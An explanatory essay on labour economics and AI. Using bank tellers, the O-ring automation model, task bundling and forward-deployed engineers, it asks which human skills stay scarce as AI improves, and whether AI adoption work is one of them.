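# Which human skills stay scarce as AI improves, and will AI adoption work be one of them?

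## What makes a human skill scarce when AI improves?

When a machine makes one kind of work cheap, the work it can't do but businesses still need tends to become more valuable. Economists have studied this shift with looms, tractors and computers, and they now disagree about which work artificial intelligence (AI) will make more valuable. Many people expect the next scarce skill to be getting AI into use inside organisations. Others think scarcity is more likely in jobs where the law requires a person to answer for the result, or in manual work. It is unclear whether any of these skills will stay scarce as AI improves, and an old case from banking shows why the question is hard to settle.

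US banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs) around 1970. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, two of a bank teller's most common tasks. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that the staff needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. The starting figure is often given as 21, as in the passage from Bessen quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* (Autor, 2015) counts about 500,000 US tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010.

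If the 35% cut in tellers per branch and the 43% rise in branches happened over the same years, the number of urban tellers fell by about 7%, so cheaper branches alone can't explain why the national total grew. Autor notes that deregulation was also encouraging banks to open branches, and that tellers became a smaller share of all US workers even as their number rose. ATMs clearly didn't eliminate teller jobs, but the evidence that they created more of them is weaker.

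The machines did change the job. Because they handled the cash, tellers spent more time talking to customers and selling them loans and cards, and Bessen argues that these remaining tasks became more valuable. A branch was now limited by how well its staff could deal with people rather than by how fast they could count money.

Then online banking arrived. Teller employment peaked around 2008, and the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30%, with job postings down by almost two-thirds. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects another 13% drop by 2035, partly because people who deposit cheques by phone have less reason to visit a branch. The phone app was no better than a teller at chatting with the owner of a local shop, but once the owner stopped coming in, that conversation was no longer a bottleneck.

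A *task* is one piece of work, such as counting a drawer of cash. A *job* is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A *bottleneck* is a task that machines have not yet taken over and that limits how much the rest of the work can produce. ATMs moved the bottleneck in bank branches from handling cash to talking with customers, and online banking later removed it because customers no longer had to bank at the counter. A *complement* to AI becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper or better, and a *substitute* becomes less valuable. *Adoption work* is the human work of getting AI into use in an organisation: choosing uses, connecting systems, testing, changing routines and training staff.

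### Scarce is different from important

A bottleneck job can still pay badly. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor compares air traffic controllers with school crossing guards. Both make quick decisions that keep vehicles from killing people, yet the median controller earned $137,380 a year and the median guard $36,370, according to lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*. Most controllers could work as crossing guards right away, but a guard would need years of training to become a controller.

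Expertise earns a premium only if people will pay for what it achieves and few people have it. Bank tellers meet only the first condition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says tellers typically need a high school diploma and short on-the-job training, and it puts their median pay at $43,030 in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers. A job can therefore survive for decades after a wave of automation without its skills becoming scarce.

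Newcomers can also keep pay from rising when demand grows. Autor cites research on US estate agents, where rising house prices drew in so many new brokers that the average broker's earnings didn't rise. Technology can make a job easier to enter, too. According to *Which skills will be most valuable in the future*, a chapter from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, ride-hailing apps tripled the number of taxi drivers and cut their pay by about 20%.

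### Todd's four conditions

Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, turns this economics into a test for choosing skills. He names four conditions under which a skill should gain value: it is hard for AI, AI deployment needs it, it produces something people want much more of, and it is hard for others to learn. He looks for skills that meet at least two and ideally all four. These ideas are standard in economics, and Autor used much the same ones ten years earlier to explain who gains from automation: complements and substitutes, the supply of workers, and demand for the product.

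*Hard for AI* is what economists call low substitution. If an employer can replace a person with a machine, the machine's price limits the person's wage. Todd gives several reasons why replacement might fail. AI learns from data, and the internet has far less data on physical movement than text. AI also learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which works best when a computer can grade each attempt immediately. A computer can do this for a maths problem but not for building a company, where success takes years to show and nobody agrees on the right answer at each step. Finally, customers or the law may require a *human in the loop*, a person who checks, approves or takes responsibility for what an AI system does.

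The second condition, that AI deployment needs the skill, is complementarity. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, another edition of Todd's article, separates it from the first with the example of a tailor who makes bespoke Neapolitan suits. AI can't easily copy the tailor, but better AI doesn't make anyone need the tailor more, so the tailor's pay should roughly follow everyone else's income. Someone who can direct a team of AI agents, or spot where their work has gone wrong, is in a better position, since each improvement in the agents raises the stakes of directing them well. (Economists have a formal version of this idea in the O-ring model, where one bad task spoils the whole output.)

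Whether a skill stays scarce also depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. A person files one tax return a year, and would still file one if AI halved the cost. But when apps made taxis cheaper and easier to book, people took many more rides. The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI halves the labour in a product and the price halves with it. At an elasticity of 1.5, purchases grow about 2.8 times and the total labour needed rises by roughly 40%. At 0.5, purchases grow only 1.4 times and the labour needed falls by about 30%. At an elasticity of one, the labour needed stays the same. The number of factory weavers rose in the nineteenth century even though, as Bessen reports, power looms removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth. Sales had to grow fiftyfold just to keep the same number of weavers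 busy.

The last condition is that others find the skill hard to learn, so higher pay doesn't quickly bring in more workers (inelastic labour supply). 80,000 Hours expects plenty of work for waiters in fancy restaurants, because richer people eat out more and like being served by a human. But it doesn't expect their pay to rise sharply, because too many people could take the job.

Electrical work in data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is one of the few jobs that seems to pass on all four counts:

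- **Hard for AI:** the work involves precise movement on sites that differ from one another, and robots have little data to learn it from.
- **Needed for deployment:** AI can't run without powered buildings full of chips.
- **Wanted in much larger amounts:** this holds for as long as companies want more computing capacity, and it is the condition most exposed to a change of plans by a few large buyers.
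- **Hard to learn:** a general construction worker can retrain as an electrician, but not in a few weeks.

80,000 Hours thinks plumbing, by contrast, passes the first test but does poorly on the other three. As evidence that wages reflect this, the non-profit points to Virginia, where many data centres are going up and electricians earn 37% more than the national average. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figure doesn't show what Virginia's electricians earned before the boom or whether its plumbers also earn more than plumbers elsewhere.

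### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems can now complete long computer tasks, especially when a machine can check the answer. The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task by how long it takes a human expert, and defines a system's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model's time horizon on software tasks was about five hours at the start of 2026, and that a newer model had reached about twelve hours by early March, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks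 that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

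When Todd wrote in June 2025, AI could do software tasks of "approximately one-hour", and he used that limit to explain why so little automation had happened. A work week is about forty times as long. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the work-week figure down to an hour.

Todd's first condition has weakened the most. He had grouped "messy" work, which lacks clear instructions and measurable results, with "long-horizon" work, which takes a long time to do and to judge. Length alone is now much less of an obstacle for AI than it was, provided something can check the result. Messiness still seems to be an obstacle, but the evidence is thin because it comes from tasks like designing AI tests and marking philosophy, which are very different from reorganising an insurer's claims department. Todd did say that faster progress could overturn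 this part of his argument.

The second condition has a less obvious problem. 80,000 Hours presents directing AI as a valuable skill both because it is hard for AI and because better AI increases the need for it. The second reason is about the need for the work, whether a person or an AI does it. If AI can write the specification, connect the systems and catch the errors, deployment still requires those tasks but not a person to do them, so adoption work could be essential to every company and still pay people badly.

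The third condition, demand for the product, hardly depends on what AI can do, since patients want treatment whoever provides it. The fourth has to cover machines as well as people, because a long apprenticeship keeps out other people but not a machine that has learned the same skill.

A 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes only half the time. Somebody has to find out which tasks failed, and that is the kind of human work Todd had in mind.

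### Limits or delays?

People often suggest four bottlenecks that could remain as AI improves. The first is adoption work, because every organisation has its own systems, records and habits, and someone has to fit AI to them. The second is legal responsibility, because a chartered engineer or a court lawyer must be able to answer for a decision. The third is physical work, where automation lags because robots lack training data and there are only millions of them, while replacing all manual labour would take about a billion. The fourth is that some customers want a person, though Todd observes that most couples who would prefer live musicians at their wedding settle for a recording because it costs much less.

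Almost everyone agrees that these bottlenecks exist today, but people disagree about whether they will last. Some argue that organisations are slow and complicated and must answer to courts, regulators and customers, and that better models won't change this. Others think adoption is mostly ordinary computer work, which AI systems that can already do a week of programming will soon be able to do too. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) ask where people working with AI will have enduring value and where the partnership is only "a brief waystation" on the road to full automation. Their example of a waystation is chess, where teams of a human and a computer briefly beat both humans and computers playing alone, until computers improved and the human no longer helped. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still work in jobs much like today's, but less sure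 about 2040.

Automation can also take decades to reduce employment. Teller numbers peaked more than thirty years after the first cash machines appeared. The ATM threatened a mid-career teller of the 1980s far less than many forecasts had suggested (Fortune, 2026), but a teller who started in 2005 had only a few years before teller numbers began to fall. Someone who starts AI adoption work in 2026 could be in either position.

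## Why can pay rise when AI takes over part of a job?

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which was more hopeful than his earlier warnings about office work. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies this idea to a lawyer. Once AI reviews her routine documents, she has more time to understand her clients and plan a strategy. The service gets better and cheaper, so clients may buy more of it. If they instead want about as much legal work as before, the firm needs fewer lawyers.

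### The O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring. He argued that if one bad step can ruin a product, the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this theory to the tasks inside one person's job in *O-Ring Automation*. Imas explains their model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

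A job has n tasks, and a worker has h hours to divide among them. The quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. The job's output is the product of the n qualities. Because the tasks are alike, the worker does best by spending h/n hours on each, which gives an output of (a × h/n)^n.

The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ (theta) for a rent r. If machines take k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k that remain, and output becomes:

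θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has four tasks, and the worker has four hours and a productivity of 1. If machines do k of the tasks, each at quality θ, output is θ^k × (4/(4 − k))^(4 − k) when k is less than 4, and θ^4 when machines do all four.

| Tasks done by machine | Worker's hours per remaining task | Output at θ = 0.5 | Output at θ = 1 | Output at θ = 3 | Output at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
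| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 7.11 | 9.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 36 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 108 | 256 |
| 4 | none | 0.06 | 1 | 81 | 256 |

At θ = 1, a machine does a task as well as the worker used to do it in an hour. Output still rises from 1 to 2.37 when the machine takes over one task and to 4 when it takes over two. The whole gain comes from the worker spending more time on the tasks she keeps, two hours each when she keeps two. This is the *focus effect*. When machines do all four tasks, output falls back to 1 because the worker has no tasks left to spend more time on.

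Because of the focus effect, a machine can be worth using even if it does a task much worse than the worker. Automating the first task multiplies output by 64/27 × θ, so output rises if θ is above 27/64, or about 0.42. If each unit of output sells for 1 and the machine rents for 0.2, θ has to be above about 0.51 for the machine to be worth renting.

Replacing the worker is much harder to justify. At θ = 1, the firm's output would fall from 4 units to 1, and it would rent four machines instead of two. The firm would gain only if her wage were higher than the value of 3 units plus the rent on two machines. Before automation she produced 1 unit, so no firm would have paid her more than the value of that unit.

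Pay can rise because the firm would now lose 3 units if she left, up from 1, so she has room to ask for more. Gans and Goldfarb claim only that labour income can rise under partial automation. How much of the gain she gets depends on who else could do the job and who else would hire her.

Firms may also automate in jumps rather than one machine at a time. Suppose θ is 1 and the rent is 1.4 per machine. With one machine, the firm brings in 2.37 and pays 1.4 in rent, which leaves 0.97, slightly less than the 1 it had without any. With two, it brings in 4 and pays 2.8, which leaves 1.2. A firm that tried only one machine would conclude that automation doesn't pay, even though it would gain from renting two.

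The model overstates the focus effect by assuming that a task done in four hours is four times as good as the same task done in one. Few letters to clients improve that much with extra time. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating two tasks at θ = 1 would double output instead of quadrupling it. The pattern would still hold, though. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, found it for a whole economy, where automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the others, but automating all of them lowers it.

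### Why exposure scores mislead

Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from an exposure score, the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with. Imas traces the best-known figures to a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who found that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. They counted a task as directly exposed if access to the AI would cut the time it takes by at least half. They made clear that this measures where AI could play a part, not which jobs will go, but many readers take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of the job will disappear.

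In the four-task example, a job with two automated tasks is 50% exposed. In the O-ring model, each worker now produces four times as much, and the firm may want more workers or fewer. The exposure score can't be used to predict which. Adding up tasks suggests that half of the work, and perhaps half of the workers, will no longer be needed. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another.

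Today's AI can partly automate many jobs but fully automate far fewer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gathers thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on tasks from their own kind of work. In 49.7% of cases, the output was usable as delivered and about as good as an average worker's (roughly θ = 1). In 27% of cases, it was better. If a job had four tasks and AI had an independent 50% chance of matching the worker on each, it would match the worker on all four about 6% of the time.

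Exposure scores can also be wrong in the other direction. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs whose steps come in a fixed order. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, a person has to check only the drafted report, which takes no longer than if AI had done only the drafting. Giving one of those steps back to a person adds a handover and another check. So a firm may let AI do a step that a person would do better.

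Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use Anthropic's AI. The steps that AI does are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Similar steps are also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI does the neighbouring steps. For many occupations, the researchers used a language model to estimate the order of the steps, but the results were similar for business processes whose order practitioners had written down. A skill that looks like a safe bottleneck on a task list may therefore be less secure if it is used between two steps that AI already does.

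### The last task in a job

Imas thinks firms gain the most from automating the last remaining task. He imagines that automating a task costs $10 million in software and integration. Suppose a firm has 200 workers who cost $100,000 a year each. If only one task is left, automating it saves $20 million a year, and the investment pays for itself in six months. If the task is one of twenty equal tasks, automating it frees 5% of everyone's time, worth $1 million a year, and the investment takes ten years to pay for itself. The focus effect would shorten that period, but probably not to six months.

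For this reason Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, even though consultants score high on exposure to AI and truck drivers score low. A consultant's job combines at least seven or eight tasks, from data analysis to winning over a nervous client, and AI that does a few of them leaves more time for the others. A long-haul driver mostly drives, while other people handle the loading and logistics, so automating the driving would eliminate the job. Roughly three million Americans drive trucks for a living, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks on limited routes.

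This seems right about what trucking firms want. It is weaker as a forecast, because firms may want to automate tasks that machines can't do. It also fits long-haul drivers better than local ones, who may unload the truck and deal with the customer at the door.

In a comment under Imas's essay, a reader uses the argument against the consultants. If firms gain most from automating the last task, they will put off automating a complicated job until other companies' products can already do nineteen of its twenty tasks. The reader warns office workers that they will become more and more valuable until firms automate the twentieth task and replace everyone at once.

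The O-ring numbers follow this pattern. The worker's value to the firm is the most it can produce with her minus what machines would produce without her. At θ = 1 that difference is 3. It peaks at θ = 3, where it is 108 minus 81, or 27. At θ = 4 it is zero, because each machine is now as good as a worker who spends all four hours on a single task. If the price of the product doesn't change, a one-third improvement in the machines is therefore enough to take her value from its peak to zero. Her pay wouldn't warn her, because it would be high and rising shortly before this happened, just as it would be if her job were safe for decades.

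Gans accepts part of this. Once full automation becomes credible, he writes, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker contributes more while the firm's alternative to her also improves. In other models, sudden losses happen for different reasons. In the chains Demirer and colleagues describe, small improvements in AI may change little until it can reliably handle a longer chain, and then it takes over several steps at once. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, study teams in which each worker can see whether the previous one made an effort. They find that a manager should give AI either all of a worker's tasks or none.

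Workers may even earn more because they expect AI to replace them. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models a firm that needs its staff to teach an AI system their jobs. In the model, staff who expect to lose their jobs have less to fear from dismissal, so the firm has to pay them more to keep them working properly. Meta has already met resistance to using its staff to train AI. In April 2026 it installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements for this purpose. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and by June the company had scaled the programme back.

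The sudden loss depends on the worked example's assumption that machines improve equally at all four tasks. In a real job, the last task is usually left to a person because machines are bad at it. Suppose machines reach a quality of 3 on three tasks but stay at 1 on the fourth. Output is 108 with the worker and 27 without her, so she is worth 81, and she becomes worth more whenever machines improve at the other three tasks. To judge whether a well-paid job is safe, it therefore helps to know how fast AI is improving at the part people still do.

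### Customers and newcomers

So far we have treated the product's price as fixed, which makes sense when only one firm automates. When every firm automates, output rises and the price falls. The effect on workers then depends on the elasticity of demand and on how easily people can enter or leave the job.

Suppose 100 workers each produce 4 units instead of 1, as they do at θ = 1 with two tasks automated. For simplicity, assume that the machines cost nothing and workers receive all the revenue. Assume also that people can move freely between this job and others at the old wage, so competition cuts the price to a quarter of what it was.

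With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy eight times as much. Producing that much takes 200 workers, so employment doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only twice as much, and 50 workers are enough. In both cases pay ends up unchanged, because each worker sells four times as many units at a quarter of the price.

Now suppose the job takes ten years to learn and nobody can enter or leave. The same 100 workers have to sell four times as much. At an elasticity of 1.5, the price has to fall by about 60%, and revenue per worker rises by 59%. At 0.5, the price has to fall to a sixteenth of its original level, and revenue per worker drops by 75%.

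Pay rises in only one of these four cases, when customers buy much more and newcomers can't enter the job. Real jobs fall somewhere between free entry and no entry, so a boom usually raises pay somewhat at first, then attracts new workers who compete the increase away. Very little kept newcomers from becoming estate agents, and the agents' average earnings didn't rise when house prices did.

AI can also change a job's entry requirements. Gans illustrates this with Autor and Thompson's framework, in which the effect depends on whether the tasks that disappear were the expert part of the job. If software takes over a clerk's routine bookkeeping, the exceptions and the awkward clients remain. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. When software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while pay falls.

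### Strong and weak bundles

The O-ring model assumes that the worker keeps whatever tasks the machines leave. But a firm could give those tasks to someone lower-paid. The economist Luis Garicano and two co-authors study when this happens. In Garicano's *The task is not the job*, a job is a bundle of tasks, and its future depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest.

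In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can help a person with one of the tasks, or do that task alone and leave the other to the person. In a *weak bundle*, the tasks can be split with little loss. AI takes over one task, the human job gets narrower, and workers lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a *strong bundle*, splitting the tasks loses a lot. AI improves the work, but a person still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

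Unpredictable demand is one reason a bundle of tasks stays together. Firms often don't know in advance which customers have simple problems, because a call about a small bug can turn into a dispute about the whole account. If they did know, they could send those customers to AI and the others to people. Wu spent time with a large customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed human agents to notice what customers weren't saying outright and to keep angry ones from going public. A senior manager there thought switching back and forth between AI and people would cost too much.

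Another is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. Garicano's example is a radiologist, who reads a scan better after talking to the patient and going through the clinical record. (He adds the difficulty of assigning blame when a person and a machine produce something together, which is mostly a question of legal liability.)

**Travel agents** had a weak bundle, because customers could search for flights and buy tickets without them once websites allowed it. Garicano puts employment at more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The remaining agents plan complicated trips and charge for it. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano thinks this happened because the machine took over the weak part of the job and left the strong part. That may be so, but the average would also rise if the worst-paid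 agents had left. The outcome was good for those who stayed, though no agent in 2000 could have been sure of staying. If 40% of the agents remain and their relative pay is up by about 14%, the occupation's total earnings are less than half what they were, relative to other workers' pay.

**Accountants and bookkeeping clerks** are Garicano's best pair of examples because they work with the same records. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow 5% by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall 6%. A clerk's entries are easy to separate from other work, while an accountant applies tax law to one client's affairs and signs the audit. The contrast fits the theory,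 but both figures are projections, and the signature also matters for legal reasons, so we can't tell from this pair how much of accountants' protection comes from the bundling of their tasks.

**Radiology** is among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, even though Imas counts more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US regulator, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk Garicano gave in July. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. But they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases, so the job looks like a strong bundle with a focus effect inside it. Growing demand for scans and rules about who may sign a diagnosis may also help explain the pay and hiring.

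**Call centres** are the hardest test, because Garicano's argument about unpredictable demand comes from customer service. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount at 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

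The contact-centre industry in the Philippines is still growing. Its association counts 1.68 million full-time staff, about 65,000 (4%) more than before, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. But employment growth is slowing while revenue from exported services is still rising, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026).

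These figures are compatible if companies are moving calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones while AI answers more of them. But Revelio Labs also describes call centres as a shrinking route into office work in middle- and lower-income countries, so the Philippines may be doing better than most of them. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wider Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and took in US$40 billion in 2025. That is about $21,000 in revenue per worker, so wages must be lower. Imas points out that firms are keener to automate when labour is expensive, so Philippine agents may be keeping their jobs because their wages are low. If so, their jobs would last for a while without their skill becoming scarce.

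A 5% fall over nearly three years is also much smaller than many people expected for a job that consists largely of talking and typing, so some of the bundle does seem to hold together. But the theory lacks a way to measure a bundle's strength in advance. Calling radiology a strong bundle and ticketing a weak one is easy now that we know what happened to them, and good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, according to the summary of Garicano's talk.

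### When firms redraw the job

Firms also decide which tasks to bundle into a job. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) starts from the observation that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. If a surgeon fills in forms, the hospital pays a surgeon's rate for that work, but if someone else does it, that person has to find out what happened in the operation. Firms divide tasks between jobs by balancing the extra wages against the extra coordination, and AI changes how they divide them.

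Whether automation splits a job or broadens it depends on how the machine connects to the work around it. Automation splits the job if the machine has standard interfaces, so that anybody can pass work to it and use what comes back. It can broaden the job if running the machine takes knowledge that only the current worker has. AI can also change how work is divided into jobs without automating anything, by making it easier for one person to continue work that another started.

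Gans applies this to radiologists in his essay. If AI reads the images, the hospital could create one job that combines advising other doctors with supervising the AI, or it could split the work between a senior clinician who advises and a specialist who monitors the model. Supervising AI, which had no effect on a radiologist's pay before, could now become a large part of it, while skill at reading images, which used to justify the salary, might earn nothing extra. An economist who compares radiologists' pay before and after AI as if the job hadn't changed could even get the direction of the effect wrong, as Gans showed in the paper's first version.

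The paper's least comforting result is that a strong bundle can protect the top job and still eliminate the less expert one below it. Suppose a bookkeeping clerk prepares the records and an accountant interprets them. If software then lets the accountant prepare the records herself, her job grows and the clerk's disappears. Under Garicano's theory, this would count as a strong bundle surviving, even though only the accountant keeps her job.

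The summary of his talk describes the opposite danger for people in the top job. If firms can split up jobs cheaply enough, AI takes most of the tasks and leaves only the "shells of jobs". Many more people can do what remains, so the extra pay collapses. That makes this splitting, or unbundling, a bigger threat to their pay than automation.

Garicano says the main scarcity in the near term will be people who can put AI to work inside organisations, because this requires understanding the workflows, the tools and the colleagues all at once. By his criteria, this work is a strong bundle. By Gans's criteria, it stays a strong bundle only while companies' systems differ enough that connecting AI to them takes inside knowledge. AI vendors have a strong incentive to sell standard connections that make this knowledge unnecessary.

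## What is AI adoption work, and how scarce is it now?

Connecting AI to a company's software is only one part of adoption work. Suppose an insurer wants AI to help settle claims for water damage to homes. The claims arrive as emails, photographs and plumbers' invoices, and claims handlers decide whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay. This example follows the steps that AI companies describe in their work with customers.

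### One deployment from start to finish

The insurer first has to choose which work to give to AI. According to OpenAI (2026), a typical project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value, and the customer's managers and staff then help pick a few routines to change. AI could safely write polite letters, but that would save little. Letting it refuse claims would save more, but a wrong refusal could end in court. The insurer might choose small claims, where AI reads the documents and proposes a payment for a handler to approve.

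The engineers then need old claims to see how handlers decide. Those files contain bank details and sometimes health records, so the legal and security departments have to agree on who may see them and where they may be sent. Setting up access is quick once they agree, but reaching agreement can be slow.

The next step is to deal with the old systems. The policies may be in a database from the 1990s and the payments in another program, and only one handler may remember which builder's invoices need a second look. Most large companies have decades of such rules in spreadsheets, exceptions and the heads of long-serving staff, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. AI can't use a rule that nobody has written down. Amazon says engineers from AWS, its cloud-computing business, build a map of the customer's data and rules for AI agents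 to consult, so that the knowledge stays when an employee leaves.

Sometimes the only way to find these rules is to watch people work. Uber sent 30 of its engineers to sit with finance, legal and personnel staff for two weeks at a time, because its technology chief thought they couldn't automate the work from process diagrams and documentation alone. Forrester reports that Uber ran sixteen of these teams over two months, and that a financial report that used to take two days now takes ten minutes.

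Before handlers rely on the system, someone has to test it. If the team runs 200 old claims through it and it proposes the same payment as the original handler in 188, an experienced handler has to review the other 12, since the original decision may have been wrong. Even a system that gets all 200 right could have a true error rate of up to about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an insurer with 10,000 such claims a month would make 150 mistakes a month. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take a perfect score on about 3,000 old claims with answers the insurer trusts.

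The insurer also has to change how its claims handlers work. A manager has to decide which claims get a full check, because handlers save no time if they reread every document before approving a payment, and they miss the AI's mistakes if they approve without reading. The manager also has to decide who deals with appeals and whether to keep handlers' bonuses for the number of claims they close.

The handlers may suspect that they are training their replacement. Lee (2026) reports from Singapore, in *The hottest new AI job*, that apart from coding, much of the job is getting sceptical teams used to the technology. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, likewise describes engineers who write software and "navigate internal politics".

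After launch, someone has to rerun the tests and fix what has broken, because new policy wording, a stormy winter or a new version of the AI model can change the results. AWS wants the customer's own engineers to take this over. They first watch, then build alongside the AWS team, and finally run the system themselves.

| Step | Technical part | Organisational part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | Checking that a model can do it | Agreeing which mistakes the company can afford |
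| Data and permissions | Access controls | Consent from legal and security staff |
| Connecting old systems | Links between programs | Finding the unwritten rules |
| Testing | Running old cases | Deciding what the right answer was |
| Redesigning the routine | New screens and alerts | Deciding who checks what |
| Winning over staff | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Maintenance | Rerunning tests, fixing faults | Giving someone the time and authority to do it |

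Lee says such projects take six weeks to six months. AWS plans cycles of about 45 days with five or six engineers at each customer, according to Quartz (2026). If a company's legal department takes three months to release the files, faster coding would do little to shorten the project.

### The forward-deployed engineer

A *forward-deployed engineer* (FDE) is a software engineer whom a vendor places with a customer to make its product work there. The data company Palantir created the role in the mid-2000s, according to *Inside the AI Revolution* by the job-data firm LinkUp, or in the early 2010s, according to Salesforce. LinkUp explains that Palantir's early customers were intelligence and defence agencies that couldn't say exactly what they needed or share their data freely. Consultants couldn't write finished software, and ordinary product engineers couldn't work inside a classified site,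 so Palantir sent its own engineers to build the software next to the people who would use it.

Palantir called its forward deployed engineers (FDEs) "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, mentions one who worked on the final assembly line at Airbus. Palantir expects its FDEs to spend about a quarter of their time with customers, and the healthcare AI company Commure expects up to half.

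An FDE writes the software that the customer will use and then tells the vendor's product team what was missing, whereas a traditional consultant recommends a solution and moves on. If three insurers all need the same link to a claims database, the vendor can build it into the product, and the fourth insurer may not need an engineer to write it. Pricing can also differ. AWS charges a fixed price tied to results instead of billing by the hour, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026).

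Former Palantir forward-deployed engineer (FDE) Aaron Zelinger's claim that FDEs "are not consultants", quoted in IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025), fits Palantir better than it fits all the other companies that use the title. Orosz found that the start-up Lindy asks its FDEs to serve as the customer's technical consultant, and some employers mainly want help closing sales. According to LeadDev, Palantir calls most imitations of the role "a half measure". Zelinger suspects that some start-ups are copying Palantir whether or not it suits their business.

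In-house adoption workers do similar work for their own employer. Uber's engineers did this, and so do the FDEs at the Singapore telecoms company Singtel, who have mostly built personnel and marketing tools for Singtel itself. AWS has advertised for a "Forward Deployed AI Integrator" to work with its own regional engineering teams. In-house workers already know the company's systems and people, and have no reason to prefer one vendor's AI. A vendor's engineers know the AI better but have a product to sell. Forrester warns that the more a vendor's engineers build into a customer's operations, the more it costs the customer to leave.

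FDEs are also only the most visible adoption workers. The claims manager who rewrites the approval rules is doing adoption work, but she is still counted as a claims manager in employment statistics. Counts of FDE vacancies therefore miss much of the work in the organisational half of the table.

### How many jobs are there?

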